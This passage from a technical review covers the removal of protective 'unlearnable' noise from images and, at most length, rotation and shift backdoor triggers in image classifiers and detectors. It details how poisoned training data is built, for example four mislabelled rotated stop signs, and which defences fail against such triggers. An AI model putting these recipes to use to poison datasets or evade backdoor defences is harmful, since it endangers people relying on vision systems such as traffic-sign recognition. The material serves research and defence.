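| Orthogonal projection | 89.4 | 89.7 | 29.5 | 89.0 | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| Greyscale | 60.9 | 67.8 | 38.9 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 10.2 |
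| JPEG | 81.1 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 43.3 | 28.9 |
| Diffusion | 87.1 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 61.5 | 34.2 | 57.5 |
| COIN | 81.6 | 24.7 | 33.7 | 79.1 | 72.0 | 19.2 |

All five noises that need no model have at least one effective countermeasure. The best result is between 87% and 90% for four of them and 72% for CUDA. JPEG compression brings the same four to about 80%, probably because the detail it discards limits how well any network can do.

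Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 45.8% for UEraser on autoregressive noise, far below the 89.36% that Dang and colleagues measured. Shorter training may explain much of the gap, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues list 80 epochs in their general settings and Dang and colleagues used 200. A low score can reflect too little training as well as strong noise.

DUNE resists removal far better than the older noises, but this may be partly because it changes each picture more in total. The 8/255 limit applies only to its pattern, while measures of visual similarity limit its tint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy with DUNE to 67.97% by standardising the colours of each picture before JPEG compression, and neither step requires a trained model. But on 100 classes of ImageNet, UEraser raised accuracy to 49.22% with DUNE, about the same as with four older noises (49.80% to 53.40%).

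Some methods for making removal-resistant noise need no model. Zhang and colleagues classify IRP, a 2024 design, as resistant to purification because it exploits flaws in how restoration methods rebuild images.

### When a better removal method arrives

An owner cannot change the noise after publishing a picture, but a developer can keep a copy and wait for better ways to counter it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore argue that the noise must withstand future methods as well as present ones. Zhang and colleagues say the same of protective noise in general, and find that claims of protection most often fail against countermeasures that target the protection directly.

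The history of these attacks supports the objection. The one-pixel shortcut, introduced in 2022, withstood adversarial training, but orthogonal projection defeated it the following year. CUDA, introduced in 2023, resisted adversarial training and JPEG compression, but in 2025 COIN restored most of the lost accuracy. DUNE has been public only since May 2026, so developers have had little time to design a countermeasure.

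Noise may be worth adding even if someone can eventually remove it, because it makes the pictures take more work to use. Zhang and colleagues propose judging protection by the extra data, computation and adaptation a developer needs to get a usable model. By that standard, most generated noise is weak, since JPEG compression takes almost no computation and restores accuracy to about 80%. Recovering most of the remaining 14 points can require long training with UEraser or a diffusion model, as well as some clean pictures to test which method works.

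Whether that expense deters a company depends on whether it can use other data. A company that wants pictures of cats can collect clean ones elsewhere, so even a small extra expense may persuade it to skip the altered ones. A company that wants to recognise a particular person has no such substitute, and that person's photographs remain useful to it for years. Delaying the company may still help the person, especially as the noise takes only seconds to generate, but a delay is much less than the lasting protection that "unlearnable" suggests.

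## How can a rotation or a shift work as a backdoor trigger?

A backdoored model works normally until a trigger appears, usually something added to the picture, such as a small patch. In 2022, two research groups separately showed that an attacker can use a rotation or a shift instead, such as turning a stop sign by 45° or moving the picture a few pixels to the side.

One of the groups started from the fact that patch triggers are sensitive to position. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with a 3 by 3 square of black and grey pixels as the trigger, then moved the square at test time. Moving it two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. This matters outside the laboratory because a camera rarely captures a patch in exactly the position it had in the training pictures. Three of the same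 researchers later worked on BATT, an attack in which the trigger is a rotation or shift of the picture.

### A few rotated stop signs

The other group built the simpler attack. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, consider an attacker who rotates some pictures through a chosen angle $\beta$, gives them the target label and slips them into the training set. The victim then trains as usual. With $n$ clean pictures and $m$ rotated ones, the training program looks for

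$$\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(R_\beta(x_j)),y_t\big),$$

where $R_\beta$ is the rotation and $y_t$ is the target label. The first sum is small when the network classifies ordinary pictures correctly. The second is small when it gives the target label to the rotated ones. A network can achieve both if it can tell a rotated sign from an upright one.

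Rotating a square picture leaves its four corners empty, and standard software fills them with black. At 45°, the black triangles cover about 17% of the picture. A network could learn to detect these triangles instead of the angle, and the backdoor would then fail on a real sign that someone had turned. Wu and colleagues avoided this by rotating a larger area of the original photograph and then cropping it to the normal size, so that the corners contain real background. For a 45° rotation, the larger area has to be about 41% wider and taller than the final picture.

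They tested the attack on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with "speed limit 20" as the target label. Their convolutional network scored 97.68% after clean training. In a single-class attack, the attacker rotates only stop signs and wants only rotated stop signs to trigger the backdoor. In a multiple-class attack, the attacker rotates pictures from many classes, and any rotated sign should trigger it. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for four trigger angles, with the numbers of pictures calculated from the poisoning rates.

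| Attack | Poisoning rate | Rotated pictures | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class | 0.01% | 4 | 14.69 | 61.97 | 69.25 | 64.81 |
| Single-class | 0.025% | 10 | 57.03 | 73.08 | 79.01 | 86.29 |
| Single-class | 0.05% | 20 | 65.92 | 87.16 | 90.00 | 92.46 |
| Multiple-class | 0.3% | 118 | 32.27 | 59.74 | 61.67 | 65.39 |
| Multiple-class | 1% | 396 | 57.69 | 79.54 | 80.68 | 80.54 |
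| Multiple-class | 3% | 1,213 | 71.96 | 87.87 | 88.87 | 88.30 |

Four mislabelled stop signs among more than 39,000 training pictures caused the network to classify 69.25% of stop signs rotated by 45° as "speed limit 20". With twenty mislabelled signs, the rate rose to 90.00%. Accuracy on ordinary signs was 97.58% and 97.62% in these two tests, almost the same as after clean training, and fell by less than one percentage point in every test in the table.

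The multiple-class attack uses far more pictures, but they are spread over 43 classes. An even spread of 396 pictures would put about nine in each class. The success rate at 45° is 80.68%, close to the 79.01% from ten rotated stop signs. The other two rates give a similar match. So a network trained on traffic signs may learn the rule largely one class at a time. The comparison is rough, because the classes in GTSRB differ in size and stop signs may be easier or harder to attack than other signs.

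The result was different for faces. Wu and colleagues took 100 people from the YouTube Faces collection, with 100 training photographs of each, and adapted two networks pretrained for face recognition. In the multiple-class attack, they poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about ten photographs, which can show at most ten of the 100 people. With a 45° rotation, the attack still succeeded 94.7% of the time on one network and 97.2% on the other. The networks must therefore have applied the rule to people who had no mislabeled rotated photographs in the training data. This may be because both networks had already learned general features of faces during pretraining, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

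The single-class attack on faces needed only one mislabelled training photograph of a person, rotated by 45°. Both networks then gave the target label to all ten of that person's rotated test photographs. Because there were only ten, each test photograph accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate.

### Why 15° is a weak trigger

A trigger works best if it almost never occurs in clean data. Slight tilts are common because photographers do not always hold the camera level and some signs lean, so the clean training set already contains correctly labeled stop signs at small angles. If a sign leans 5° one way and the attacker turns it 15° the other way, the result is a sign at 10°, which looks much like an ordinary picture. The training set then contains nearly identical pictures with different labels. A 45° rotation mostly avoids this problem because clean pictures rarely show signs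 near that angle.

The face results show the same weakness more strongly. With ten poisoned photographs from many people, a 15° trigger succeeded only 1.4% of the time with one network and 4.8% with the other. With a hundred photographs, the rates rose to 56.4% and 42.2%, still far below the 94.7% and 97.2% reached with ten photographs at 45°.

To predict which angles would work, Wu and colleagues also rotated pictures through angles from 0° to 180° and measured the loss of a cleanly trained network at each one. A high loss means that the rotated pictures are far from anything the network can classify. The attack success rate broadly rose with this loss, and on GTSRB, angles with a loss above 0.1 made good triggers. The success rate can change abruptly with the angle. In one setting, a 30° trigger never worked, while a 50° trigger worked almost every time.

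The attacker does not have to reproduce the angle exactly at test time. In the multiple-class attack on GTSRB, a network poisoned at 30° gave the target label to at least half of the signs at angles from about 25° to 45°. With a 90° trigger, the range was about 75° to 110°.

### Turning one object in a scene

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture. An object detector finds each object in a scene, draws a box around it and labels the box. To attack a detector, Wu and colleagues pasted a rotated bottle into other people's pictures and left the rest of the scene upright:

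$$x'=x\otimes\big(1-R_\beta(M)\big)+R_\beta\big(x_b\otimes M\big).$$

Here $x$ is the scene, $x_b$ is a picture of a bottle, and $M$ is a mask that is 1 on the bottle and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The program first scales the bottle and its mask and moves them to the chosen place. The first term then cuts a bottle-shaped hole in the scene, and the second fills it with the rotated bottle.

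The attack has two versions. To make the detector misclassify the bottle, the attacker draws a correct box around it and labels the box "person". To hide the bottle, the attacker adds no box, so the detector is trained to ignore it. The hiding version suits an attacker who can change the pictures but not the annotations.

The scenes came from PASCAL VOC, a standard detection dataset with 20 kinds of object and about 16,000 training pictures. The table below shows the results at a poisoning rate of 1%. Its last column gives the share of rotated bottles that a detector trained on clean data missed.

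| Angle | Labelled "person" (%) | Hidden (%) | Missed without any attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 99.0 | 84.5 | 36.4 |
| 30° | 99.1 | 92.0 | 49.1 |
| 45° | 99.2 | 92.1 | 59.3 |
| 90° | 94.2 | 94.9 | 79.7 |

The hiding attack succeeds at large angles largely because the detector already misses many bottles rotated that far. At 90° the poison raised the share of missed bottles by only about 15 percentage points, compared with 48 at 15°. The misclassification attack is stronger evidence that the detector learned to treat rotation as a trigger, because difficulty recognizing tilted bottles is unlikely on its own to make a detector label them as people.

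Unlike larger angles, a 15° trigger makes the detector miss many more upright bottles. Before the attack, the detector found 85.7% of them. After poisoning at 15°, it found 69.0% with the misclassification version and 67.6% with the hiding version. At the other angles, it found between 84.6% and 88.1%. A developer who tested the detector on bottles would therefore be more likely to notice the 15° attack. The detector's overall precision on the 20 kinds of object would not reveal any of these attacks, since it was slightly higher after each one than before.

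### A real stop sign

Rotating a picture digitally tilts the background along with the sign, but turning a real sign leaves the street upright. A network that had learned the tilted background as its trigger would not react to the real sign. Wu and colleagues therefore turned a real stop sign outdoors, using a phone taped to it as a level, and took 30 photographs at each angle. They tested these photographs on the networks they had already poisoned with digitally rotated pictures.

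Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, first on digital test pictures and then on the outdoor photographs.

| Attack | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class, 0.05% | 65.92 → 52.22 | 87.16 → 87.77 | 90.00 → 94.44 | 92.46 → 87.77 |
| Multiple-class, 3% | 71.96 → 48.88 | 87.87 → 88.88 | 88.87 → 96.66 | 88.30 → 97.77 |

At rotations of 30° or more, the attack worked about as well outdoors as on digital pictures, so the networks had learned mainly from the sign itself. The 15° trigger was much weaker outdoors, where its success rate fell from 57.69% to 14.44% in the multiple-class attack at a 1% poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suspect that outdoor conditions disturb small rotations more. For example, a slight tilt of the camera removes a larger share of a 15° angle than of a 45° one.

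All the networks classified the upright sign correctly. But the test used one sign in front of one background, so it is weak evidence about other streets, distances or weather. Differences of a few points are also unimportant because the sample is small. Each figure probably combines three trained networks, since a rate of 94.44% is impossible with 30 photographs but corresponds to 85 out of 90.

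To imitate poor cameras, Wu and colleagues also degraded the outdoor photographs. Even the heaviest JPEG compression and noise lowered the single-class attack's success rate by at most about 10%. Blurring lowered it by about 30%, and stronger blurring made little further difference.

The bottle attack was also filmed, using a bottle that was not in the training data. One detector labeled the rotated bottle a person with more than 80% confidence. The other detector's confidence in the bottle label fell below the 50% needed to report a bottle. The demonstration did not measure a success rate. The stated poisoning rate of 0.01% is also doubtful, because the paper gives the same detection results under a rate of 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

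Wu and colleagues chose rotation because an attacker can control it without controlling the camera. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the picture, which would make size a poor trigger, but its angle stays nearly the same. However, *CIS-BA* (2025), a later study of backdoors in object detectors, notes that few kinds of object can be rotated this way in the real world. For example, a stop sign at 45° would look wrong to any driver, although a tilted bottle attracts no attention.

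### Teaching the network one particular angle

In *BATT* ("backdoor attack with transformation-based triggers"), Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) set out to build a backdoor that activates at one rotation angle but not at others. The attack also has a translation version, which shifts the picture sideways. For CIFAR-10, the attacker prepares the data in three steps.

1. **Select the pictures to mislabel.** The program picks 5% of the training set at random, or 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures.
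2. **Apply the trigger.** It rotates each selected picture 16° counterclockwise, or moves it 6 pixels to the right, and changes its label to the target class.
3. **Transform everything else.** It rotates each of the other 47,500 pictures by a random angle between −10° and 10°, or shifts it by up to 3 pixels in either direction. These pictures keep their correct labels.

If $T(x;\theta)$ is the picture $x$ after a transformation of size $\theta$, and $\theta^*$ is the size chosen as the trigger, the finished training set is

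$$\big\{(T(x_i;\theta^*),\,y_t)\ :\ i\in\text{selected}\big\}\ \cup\ \big\{(T(x_i;\theta_i),\,y_i)\ :\ i\notin\text{selected}\big\},$$

with a new random $\theta_i$ for every picture in the second group.

The third step separates BATT from simple rotation. If the attacker left it out and all the other pictures were perfectly upright, any rotation would identify a mislabelled picture, and the network could learn to give the target label to every tilted picture. A user's slightly tilted photograph would then set off the backdoor by accident. With the third step, the training set contains thousands of tilted pictures with correct labels. A network that reacted to every tilt would get these wrong and have a high loss, so it has to learn the difference between 10° and 16°.

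That difference is small. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a point at the middle of an edge moves about 2.8 pixels when the picture rotates by 10° and about 4.5 pixels when it rotates by 16°. Points nearer the centre move less. For the shift, the network has to distinguish a move of 3 pixels from one of 6, and every point moves by the same amount.

The third step also makes the attack harder to carry out. The 5% poisoning rate counts only the mislabelled pictures, but the attacker has to change every picture in the dataset. This works for someone who prepares and publishes a whole dataset, but not for the attacker Wu and colleagues consider, who can only slip a few pictures into someone else's collection.

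### How well BATT works

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and compared their triggers with the patch used in BadNets. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy | GTSRB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.26 | 9.98 | 97.51 | 5.75 |
| BadNets patch | 91.95 | 97.24 | 97.39 | 94.79 |
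| 16° rotation | 90.35 | 99.70 | 97.32 | 99.97 |
| 6-pixel shift | 91.74 | 99.66 | 96.77 | 99.92 |

Both triggers work almost every time. They lower accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly, although the rotation lowers it by about two points on CIFAR-10. The choice of target label hardly affected success rates, which stayed between 99.90% and 100% for three different targets on GTSRB.

Very small rotations and shifts failed as triggers. Xu and colleagues explain that the poisoned pictures then look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, which lowers both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy. The same problem weakened the 15° trigger in the other study.

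The backdoor is less selective than the third step was meant to make it. When Xu and colleagues tested other angles and shifts on GTSRB, the success rate fell as they moved away from the trained value, but it was still fairly high at some nearby values. The training data help explain this, since they contain many correctly labelled pictures with added rotations up to 10° and many mislabelled ones at 16°, but almost nothing that would determine the network's answer at 13° or 20°. Xu and colleagues left the problem for future work. They also did not test the attack without the third step, so their results do not show how much selectivity it adds.

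They tested the rotation trigger on real objects by photographing traffic signs with an iPhone held at different angles. The network classified every sign at the trigger angle as "speed limit 30", the target label, and classified the signs at other angles correctly. They do not report how many photographs they took, so this is weaker evidence than the outdoor test with the stop sign.

### Two different results for nearly the same angle

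On GTSRB, Xu and colleagues' 16° rotation succeeded 99.97% of the time, while Wu and colleagues' best result with 15° was 71.96% on digital pictures. The extra degree probably doesn't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues mislabelled 5% of the pictures, against at most 3% in the other study, and used a different network. The third step of their method may also have helped, because it forces the network to measure small angles accurately. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

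The network may also have relied partly on the corners that a rotation leaves empty. Xu and colleagues do not describe how they filled them. If the corners were black, as they are with standard software, they would cover about 11% of the picture at 16° and at most about 7% at 10° or less. The third step would stop the network from treating every black corner as a trigger, but the network could still use the size of the corners to estimate the angle. The iPhone photographs are evidence against this being the whole explanation, since a photograph of a real sign has no black corners.

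The same doubt is harder to dismiss for the shift. Moving a picture 6 pixels to the right empties a strip 6 pixels wide along the left edge, which is 19% of a CIFAR-10 picture. If the strip were black, the network could treat it as a large patch and would not need to detect that the object had moved. Xu and colleagues tested the shift only on digital pictures, and it would be difficult to use with real objects. The attacker would have to control where the object appears in the frame, and any software that crops the picture around the object would undo the shift.

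### What later experiments repeated

Other researchers have tested their defences against BATT. To do this, they first had to train backdoored networks, which also provide a check on the attack.

*IBD-PSC* (2024), a study of how to detect triggered pictures, used the 16° rotation with a 10% poisoning rate. With ResNet-18, the attack's success rate was 100% on CIFAR-10, 99.8% on GTSRB and 99.7% on 200 classes of ImageNet. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was still above 80% when the poisoning rate was 2%. On the ImageNet classes, the network classified only 69.5% of clean pictures correctly. Networks with six other backdoors classified between 76.8% and 82.3% of the same pictures correctly, so the rotation may reduce ordinary accuracy more when the task is harder.

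Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. BATT succeeded 99.9% of the time, while a clean transformer gave the target label to 7.7% of the triggered pictures. The attack therefore also works on an architecture very different from ResNet-18.

Neither study is a fully independent check, because both made their poisoned data with BackdoorBox, a toolkit that three of BATT's four authors helped write. They also add little evidence for translation, because *IBD-PSC* used only the rotation, and Li, Arora and colleagues reported BATT as a single attack without separating its two triggers. Two groups have designed and tested their own rotation triggers, but the evidence for translation still comes mainly from Xu and colleagues' digital experiments.

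## Do augmentation and backdoor defences stop a rotation trigger?

Rotation works as a trigger because clean training sets contain few rotated pictures. The obvious remedy is to rotate every training picture by a random angle, so that the network also sees rotated pictures with correct labels. Developers seldom do this. Wu and colleagues reviewed published training recipes and found no benchmark classifier or detector that used random rotation. The augmentation methods that included it rotated pictures by at most 30° in either direction.

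They tested the remedy on GTSRB traffic signs, using ten mislabelled stop signs for the single-class attack and 396 mislabelled signs for the multiple-class attack. Each cell gives the two attack success rates in percent, with the single-class rate first.

| Random rotation in training | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.03 / 57.69 | 73.08 / 79.54 | 79.01 / 80.68 | 86.29 / 80.54 |
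| Up to 15° either way | 0.00 / 1.09 | 65.92 / 59.54 | 85.92 / 82.42 | 89.62 / 82.23 |
| Up to 30° either way | 0.00 / 0.69 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 72.59 / 52.05 | 97.40 / 82.28 |
| Up to 45° either way | 0.00 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.81 | 93.70 / 73.61 |

Random rotation during training stops a rotation trigger if the range of random angles includes the trigger's angle. If the trigger's angle is outside that range, random rotation helps much less and sometimes makes the attack stronger.

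### Correct and false labels at each angle

The training program cannot tell the poisoned pictures from the others, so it rotates them too. If the trigger is a rotation by $\beta$ and the program turns each picture by up to $a$ in either direction, the network sees

$$\text{correct labels at angles from } -a \text{ to } a,\qquad \text{false labels at angles from } \beta-a \text{ to } \beta+a.$$

With a 30° trigger and random rotation of up to 45° in either direction, correctly labelled pictures end up at angles from −45° to 45° and mislabelled ones at angles from −15° to 75°, so a sign at 30° falls in both ranges. All rotations are equally likely, so in the multiple-class attack the network is trained on about 99 correctly labelled pictures near 30° for each mislabelled one, and predicting the correct label there lowers its loss.

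Training images rotated by between 45° and 75°, though, have only false labels. When Wu and colleagues tested the multiple-class attack at other angles, they found that the backdoor now worked at larger angles. At least half of the signs received the target label at 65° to 80°, instead of at 25° to 45°, and the success rate peaked at about 60%. An attacker would only have to turn the sign further, while a developer who checked the original angle would conclude that the backdoor had gone. The new range starts well above 45°, probably because the network generalizes from the correctly labelled images to slightly larger angles.

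*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a similar problem with other kinds of trigger. Defences that made a network unlearn the known trigger reduced that trigger's success to chance, but alternative triggers, computed separately for each picture, still worked.

Rotation up to 15° has a different effect on a 45° trigger, raising the single-class attack's success rate from 79.01% to 85.92%. The correctly labelled images then range from −15° to 15° and the mislabelled ones from 30° to 60°, so the ranges do not overlap. The network trains on the ten mislabelled stop signs at new angles in every epoch, so it probably learns a broader rule than it would from ten fixed pictures. The largest rise, from 86.29% to 97.40%, came from combining a 90° trigger with rotation up to 30°. The rises in the multiple-class attack were below two percentage points and could be chance.

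Augmentation can make the attack easier to carry out even when it lowers the success rate at the trigger angle. With a 90° trigger and augmentation by rotations of up to 45°, the multiple-class success rate fell by about seven points, but the range of angles that worked at least half the time widened from between 75° and 110° to between 60° and 135°. The falsely labelled images in this case cover angles from 45° to 135°, which fits the wider range well. Accuracy on upright signs did not reveal the attack, as it stayed between 96.29% and 98.04% in all the augmentation tests.

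BATT, Xu and colleagues' attack with a 16° rotation trigger, already tilts the correctly labelled pictures slightly to distinguish them from the trigger. A developer's augmentation would make that distinction less clear by rotating the mislabelled pictures too. If it rotated pictures by up to 15°, there would be about eight correct labels for every false one at 16°, so the trigger should weaken. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

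Augmentation was less reliable on faces. With a hundred mislabelled photographs from many people, a 30° trigger still succeeded 22.5% of the time and a 45° trigger 58.4% of the time after augmentation with rotations of up to 45°. On traffic signs, both rates were below 1%. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The black corners that their augmentation software leaves by default may have helped the network detect the angle.

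### Rotating through the full circle

Randomly rotating the training images by up to 180° in either direction covers every angle, so an attacker can't choose a trigger angle outside the range. Correctly and falsely labelled images then appear at the same angles, and the angle no longer helps to predict the target label. Wu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell to about zero for every trigger angle they tried.

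But full rotation also stops the network from using direction, which it needs to tell some signs apart. The arrow on a German "keep right" sign points diagonally down to the right, and a quarter turn clockwise makes it a "keep left" sign. The training set would therefore contain nearly identical pictures under both labels, and the network could not tell which label was right. Wu and colleagues, using the example of left-turn and right-turn signs, argue that such training usually lowers accuracy, although they do not measure the loss. Full rotation makes more sense for pictures with no natural upright position.

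An attacker could also combine the rotation with another trigger, such as a patch. Random rotation would then remove only part of the signal.

### Object detectors

Wu and colleagues also tried augmentation on the detectors they had poisoned with rotated bottles. The table shows how adding random rotation of up to 45° changed the results. All figures are percentages.

| Trigger | Rotated bottle labelled "person" | Upright bottles found | Rotated bottle hidden | Upright bottles found |
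|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 99.0 → 94.2 | 69.0 → 28.3 | 84.5 → 58.7 | 67.6 → 64.7 |
| 30° | 99.1 → 96.2 | 85.2 → 45.4 | 92.0 → 61.6 | 85.2 → 73.4 |
| 45° | 99.2 → 95.8 | 86.0 → 65.5 | 92.1 → 76.6 | 84.6 → 76.0 |
| 90° | 94.2 → 90.5 | 88.1 → 88.4 | 94.9 → 87.9 | 85.9 → 84.1 |

The misclassification attack lost at most five points under augmentation. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because augmentation rotates the whole scene. A bottle leaning 30° relative to the table keeps that angle when both are rotated, and a detector can learn it.

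The same process probably explains why the detector became so poor at finding upright bottles. If augmentation rotates a scene containing a bottle tilted by 15° 15° the other way, the bottle ends up upright but keeps the label "person". Augmentation therefore spread the false label to upright bottles, while rotated ones continued to trigger the backdoor.

Augmentation did more against the hiding attack, but it is hard to say how much of the backdoor remained. The poisoned detector trained with augmentation misses 61.6% of bottles at 30°, while a clean detector trained without rotation already misses 49.1%. The study does not include a clean detector trained with the same augmentation, which would be a fairer comparison.

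### Searching for a small patch

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network. For each label $y$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any picture:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta((1-m)\otimes x_i+m\otimes p),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

Here $p$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask that determines where the pattern covers the picture, and the last term penalises large masks. A BadNets trigger of a few pixels gives the target label a much smaller mask than the other labels. The program expresses the difference as an anomaly index and reports a backdoor if the index is above 2.

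Rotation does not fit this formula because it replaces each pixel with a value from elsewhere in the same picture, so no single pattern $p$ can reproduce it on every picture. For triggers of 45° and 90°, Wu and colleagues measured indices of 1.01 and 1.03 on traffic signs and 0.09 and 0.72 on faces, so Neural Cleanse missed all four backdoors. Xu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse recovered a patch much like the real one from a BadNets network, but only meaningless patterns from networks with their rotation and shift triggers.

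SentiNet, another defence they tested, looks for the part of a picture that most influences the network's output. It found the BadNets patch but no trigger region for rotation or translation, since both triggers affect the whole picture. Abbasi and colleagues note that many older defences work against reusable patches but are less effective when the trigger differs from one input to the next. A fixed rotation also differs in this way, because the pixel changes it makes depend on the picture.

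### Testing each input as it arrives

STRIP, also from 2019, checks pictures when someone submits them to the network. It blends each one with several clean pictures and measures the entropy of the predictions,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. Blending an ordinary sign with other pictures confuses the network and gives a high entropy. A strong patch remains visible in the blend, so the network keeps giving the target label with confidence and the entropy stays low.

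Wu and colleagues set STRIP to reject 10% of clean pictures, a rate at which random guessing would also catch 10% of triggered ones. STRIP caught 9.65% of the signs rotated by 45° and 10.47% of those rotated by 90°. On faces, it caught 1.96% at 45° and none at 90°, because the rotated photographs had higher entropy than the clean ones. They suspect that blending in an upright picture removes the evidence of rotation.

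Newer detectors do far better. *IBD-PSC* compared four of them on BATT using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Detector | What it changes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blends the picture with others | 0.449 | 0.554 |
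| TeCo | Corrupts the picture, for example with noise | 0.914 | 0.690 |
| SCALE-UP | Multiplies all pixel values | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| IBD-PSC | Enlarges some of the network's parameters | 0.999 | 0.998 |

SCALE-UP probably does well because making a picture brighter does not change its angle. IBD-PSC leaves the picture alone and changes the network. It multiplies the parameters of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, by 1.5. It starts at the last such layer and works towards the input until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a hundred clean pictures. From that point it makes five altered networks, each with one more enlarged layer than the one before, and calculates

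$$\mathrm{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}F_k(x)_{y'}.$$

Here $y'$ is the original network's answer, and $F_k(x)_{y'}$ is the probability that altered network $k$ gives it. A score above 0.9 marks the picture as triggered. Under some assumptions about the network's features, sufficient enlargement pushes every prediction towards the backdoor's target label. This changes the labels of clean pictures but not of triggered ones, which already have the target label.

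This method does not depend on the trigger's shape, which may be why it works on rotation. Its AUROC for BATT was 0.969 on GTSRB, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed above 0.98 at poisoning rates as low as 2%. But the developer needs access to the network's parameters, and the method only flags suspicious inputs without removing the backdoor from the network.

### Finding the poisoned training pictures

A developer who has the training data can try to delete the mislabelled pictures and train again. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, both from 2018, assume that a poisoned network represents mislabelled and ordinary pictures differently in its internal features. Spectral Signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the features $h(x_i)$ for one label vary most and gives each picture the score

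$$s_i=\big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average. It then removes the pictures with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the developer expects to be poisoned. Activation Clustering uses an automatic grouping method to split the features into clusters.

The table gives results for the multiple-class attack at poisoning rates of 0.3% on traffic signs and 0.1% on faces. Each cell shows the share of poisoned pictures removed, followed by the share of clean pictures lost.

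| Data and trigger | Spectral Signatures (%) | Activation Clustering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 45° | 76.75 / 17.80 | 79.82 / 39.91 |
| Traffic signs, 90° | 74.70 / 17.81 | 59.49 / 38.35 |
| Faces, 45° | 4.00 / 15.01 | 76.00 / 13.98 |
| Faces, 90° | 40.00 / 14.97 | 40.00 / 13.94 |

The averages combine very different results from individual runs. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments with different random seeds, which change the network's starting parameters. In some runs the rotated pictures formed a separate cluster, while in others they mixed with the clean ones. On faces with a 90° trigger, Spectral Signatures found no poisoned photographs in three of the five runs. Its average of 40% suggests that it found all ten in each of the other two.

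Activation Clustering was just as erratic. Wu and colleagues report that on traffic signs with a 90° trigger, it removed more than 98% of the poisoned images in four runs and none in the fifth. The average would then be at least 78%, which fits the 45° row of the table but not the 90° row, so they may have given the wrong angle.

Spectral Signatures was steadier on traffic signs. It removed three-quarters of the poisoned pictures, but after retraining the attack still succeeded about 42% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% before. On faces with the 90° trigger, the attack succeeded about 57% of the time on average. Activation Clustering lowered the attack's average success rate to about 15% in its traffic-sign test, but a developer trains a network once and cannot tell whether the defence failed in that run.

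The number of clean pictures lost is also high compared with the 118 signs or ten faces the attacker added. The developer does not know which label the attacker chose, so must search them all. On the face data, removing 15 photographs from each of the 100 people discards 1,500 out of about 10,000, which accounts for the 15% loss.

### Repairing the trained network

A developer who has only the finished network can try to remove the backdoor by training the network further on clean pictures. On GTSRB, Xu and colleagues found that 30 epochs of this fine-tuning had little effect on BATT. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, substantially lowered the attack's success rate only after it had removed more than 95%, and by then accuracy on ordinary signs had also fallen sharply.

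They also tested two more elaborate methods. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean pictures, then trains the original to respond to the same parts of each picture as the copy. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) uses clean pictures to find a path of well-performing networks between two sets of parameters, then picks a network on that path. The table gives the attack success rate after repair, in percent.

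| Repair method | BadNets patch | 16° rotation | 6-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 0.21 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| MCR | 0.14 | 61.97 | 64.48 |

NAD and MCR both almost eliminated the patch backdoor. NAD had no effect on the other two backdoors, and MCR left them working most of the time. The reason for this difference is unclear. Clean pictures contain neither the patch nor the trigger rotation, so a lack of examples contradicting the backdoor cannot explain it alone. The network may detect rotation with the same edge features it uses to recognise signs, and repairing it on clean pictures would preserve those features.

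### Altering pictures before the network sees them

In 2021, Li and colleagues proposed flipping or shrinking every test picture to disturb patch triggers. The method needs no extra data or access to the network's parameters. The shrinking version, ShrinkPad, also adds padding around the picture. Shrinking doesn't change rotation, so a stop sign rotated by 16° stays at 16°. BATT exploits this by using rotation as a trigger.

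In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of altering pictures before classification, including their own, against BATT on CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of ImageNet. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean pictures followed by the attack success rate.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet, 50 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.48 / 100 | 67.76 / 100 |
| ShrinkPad | 86.13 / 100 | 70.40 / 100 |
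| BDMAE | 91.71 / 100 | 58.88 / 100 |
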